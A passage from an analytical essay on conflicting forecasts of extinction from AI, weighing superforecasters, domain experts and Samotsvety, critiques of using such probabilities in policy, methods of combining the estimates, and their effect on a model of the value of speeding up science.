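Supporters of Samotsvety can point out that its members prepared well. Most had at least read a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which the team discussed section by section, and about five had some AI expertise. In *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, the author says he trusts the team's forecasts more than the superforecasters' but admits that he is biased. A commenter there noted that his own accuracy on Metaculus was comparable to that of the community's combined forecast. The superforecasters' supporters can reply that 88 people are a better sample than 11 who know each other and read the same report.

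The superforecasters and Samotsvety both have good records on short-range questions, but Samotsvety's estimate of the risk from AI, 25%, is more than 60 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Even allowing for the difference in definitions, a good record doesn't lead to any particular view of the risk. Anyone who cites one group's record as a reason to believe its estimate needs a further reason for choosing that group over the other.

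### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, or by deducing it from a trustworthy model, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar cases and no accepted theory for extinction from AI. The only other support is the forecaster's record, which they argue can't be checked for such an event. They therefore consider these forecasts guesses, and think a government needs a better justification to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models.

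*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes, or sets of comparable events, to estimate the danger of superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff grants that such AI is unprecedented in a real sense. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution is no evidence about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. They are probably too quick to dismiss past cases, which are surely some evidence. If every major new technology had nearly wiped out humanity, that would be alarming. But people can choose among so many comparisons that past cases can't justify a forecast of 3% over one of 0.38%.

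Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because the logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens. They think this pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. But the score doesn't distort an honest estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by answering 5.05%, which is her honest estimate even though it is near the top of her range on a logarithmic scale.

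The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed their essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no list of past cases. That answers the claim that such probabilities are meaningless, but not the claim that a government needs reasons its citizens could accept. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) makes the more practical argument that probabilities allow people to see who is consistently right about AI progress. Hickman works for Metaculus and helped to run the XPT's analysis, so she has an interest in forecasting, but her point is fair. She also recommends using probabilities alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger said that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts when they discuss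 these risks, and that writing them down makes it easier to see where people disagree.

Karger's argument is the most convincing, because a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it believed one. Suppose a safeguard would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, and the American government values each of its 340 million citizens' lives at $10 million. The safeguard is then worth buying if the risk is above about 0.03%. Experts and superforecasters both put the risk well above that, so the government should buy it whichever group is right. If the safeguard cost $5 trillion, the threshold would be about 1.5%, and the government would have to decide which group to believe.

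Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is a sensible starting point, but it would rule out the $100 billion safeguard if its only benefit was preventing extinction, even though the safeguard is worthwhile at the superforecasters' low estimate. Their objection does apply to the assumption that the safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk, which is at least as much of a guess as the risk estimate.

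### Combining the estimates

A policymaker who can't decide between the groups could combine their estimates. The arithmetic mean of 3% and 0.38% is 1.7%. Many forecasters, including Samotsvety, prefer the geometric mean of odds:

combined odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂), where odds = *p*/(1 − *p*)

This gives √(0.0309 × 0.0038) ≈ 0.0109, or a probability of 1.1%.

The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean depends on what the disagreement means. If only one group is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability of extinction is the arithmetic mean of their forecasts. If both are trying to measure the same thing and are as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor, the geometric mean makes more sense. *Dissolving AI risk* defended the geometric mean as the default but conceded that there was a reasonable argument for simple means too.

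A few very high estimates can dominate an arithmetic mean, and a single answer of 0%, which some superforecasters gave, reduces a geometric mean to zero. Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest forecasts before combining the rest, which helps with both problems.

Choosing whose estimates to include can matter more than choosing the formula. Samotsvety's 25% is for takeover instead of extinction, but treating it as a third estimate of the same risk shows how much could change:

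| Estimates combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 3%, 0.38% and 25% | 9.5% | 3.3% |

### What the choice means for science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether society should speed up science, which makes people richer and healthier but might also help someone engineer a terrible virus. To answer this, he had to decide which group to believe. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

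As long as no disaster can end civilisation, he doesn't have to choose. The benefits of science exceed the harm unless new biological dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, and the XPT forecasts are substantially lower.

The result changes once he includes extinction, because by his calculation the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the experts are right, then in one version of his model, faster science does more harm than good for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare, which is a low threshold for people who care about future generations. If the risk is 140 times smaller and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about 14,000 years.

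Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, at odds of about 3 to 1, but the experts' estimate still matters at those odds because it is so much higher. If the superforecasters' figure has a 75% chance of being right and the experts' has a 25% chance, the average risk is about 36 times the superforecasters' estimate, and the bar falls from 14,000 years to about 390. A geometric mean with the same weights would put the bar at about 4,000 years.
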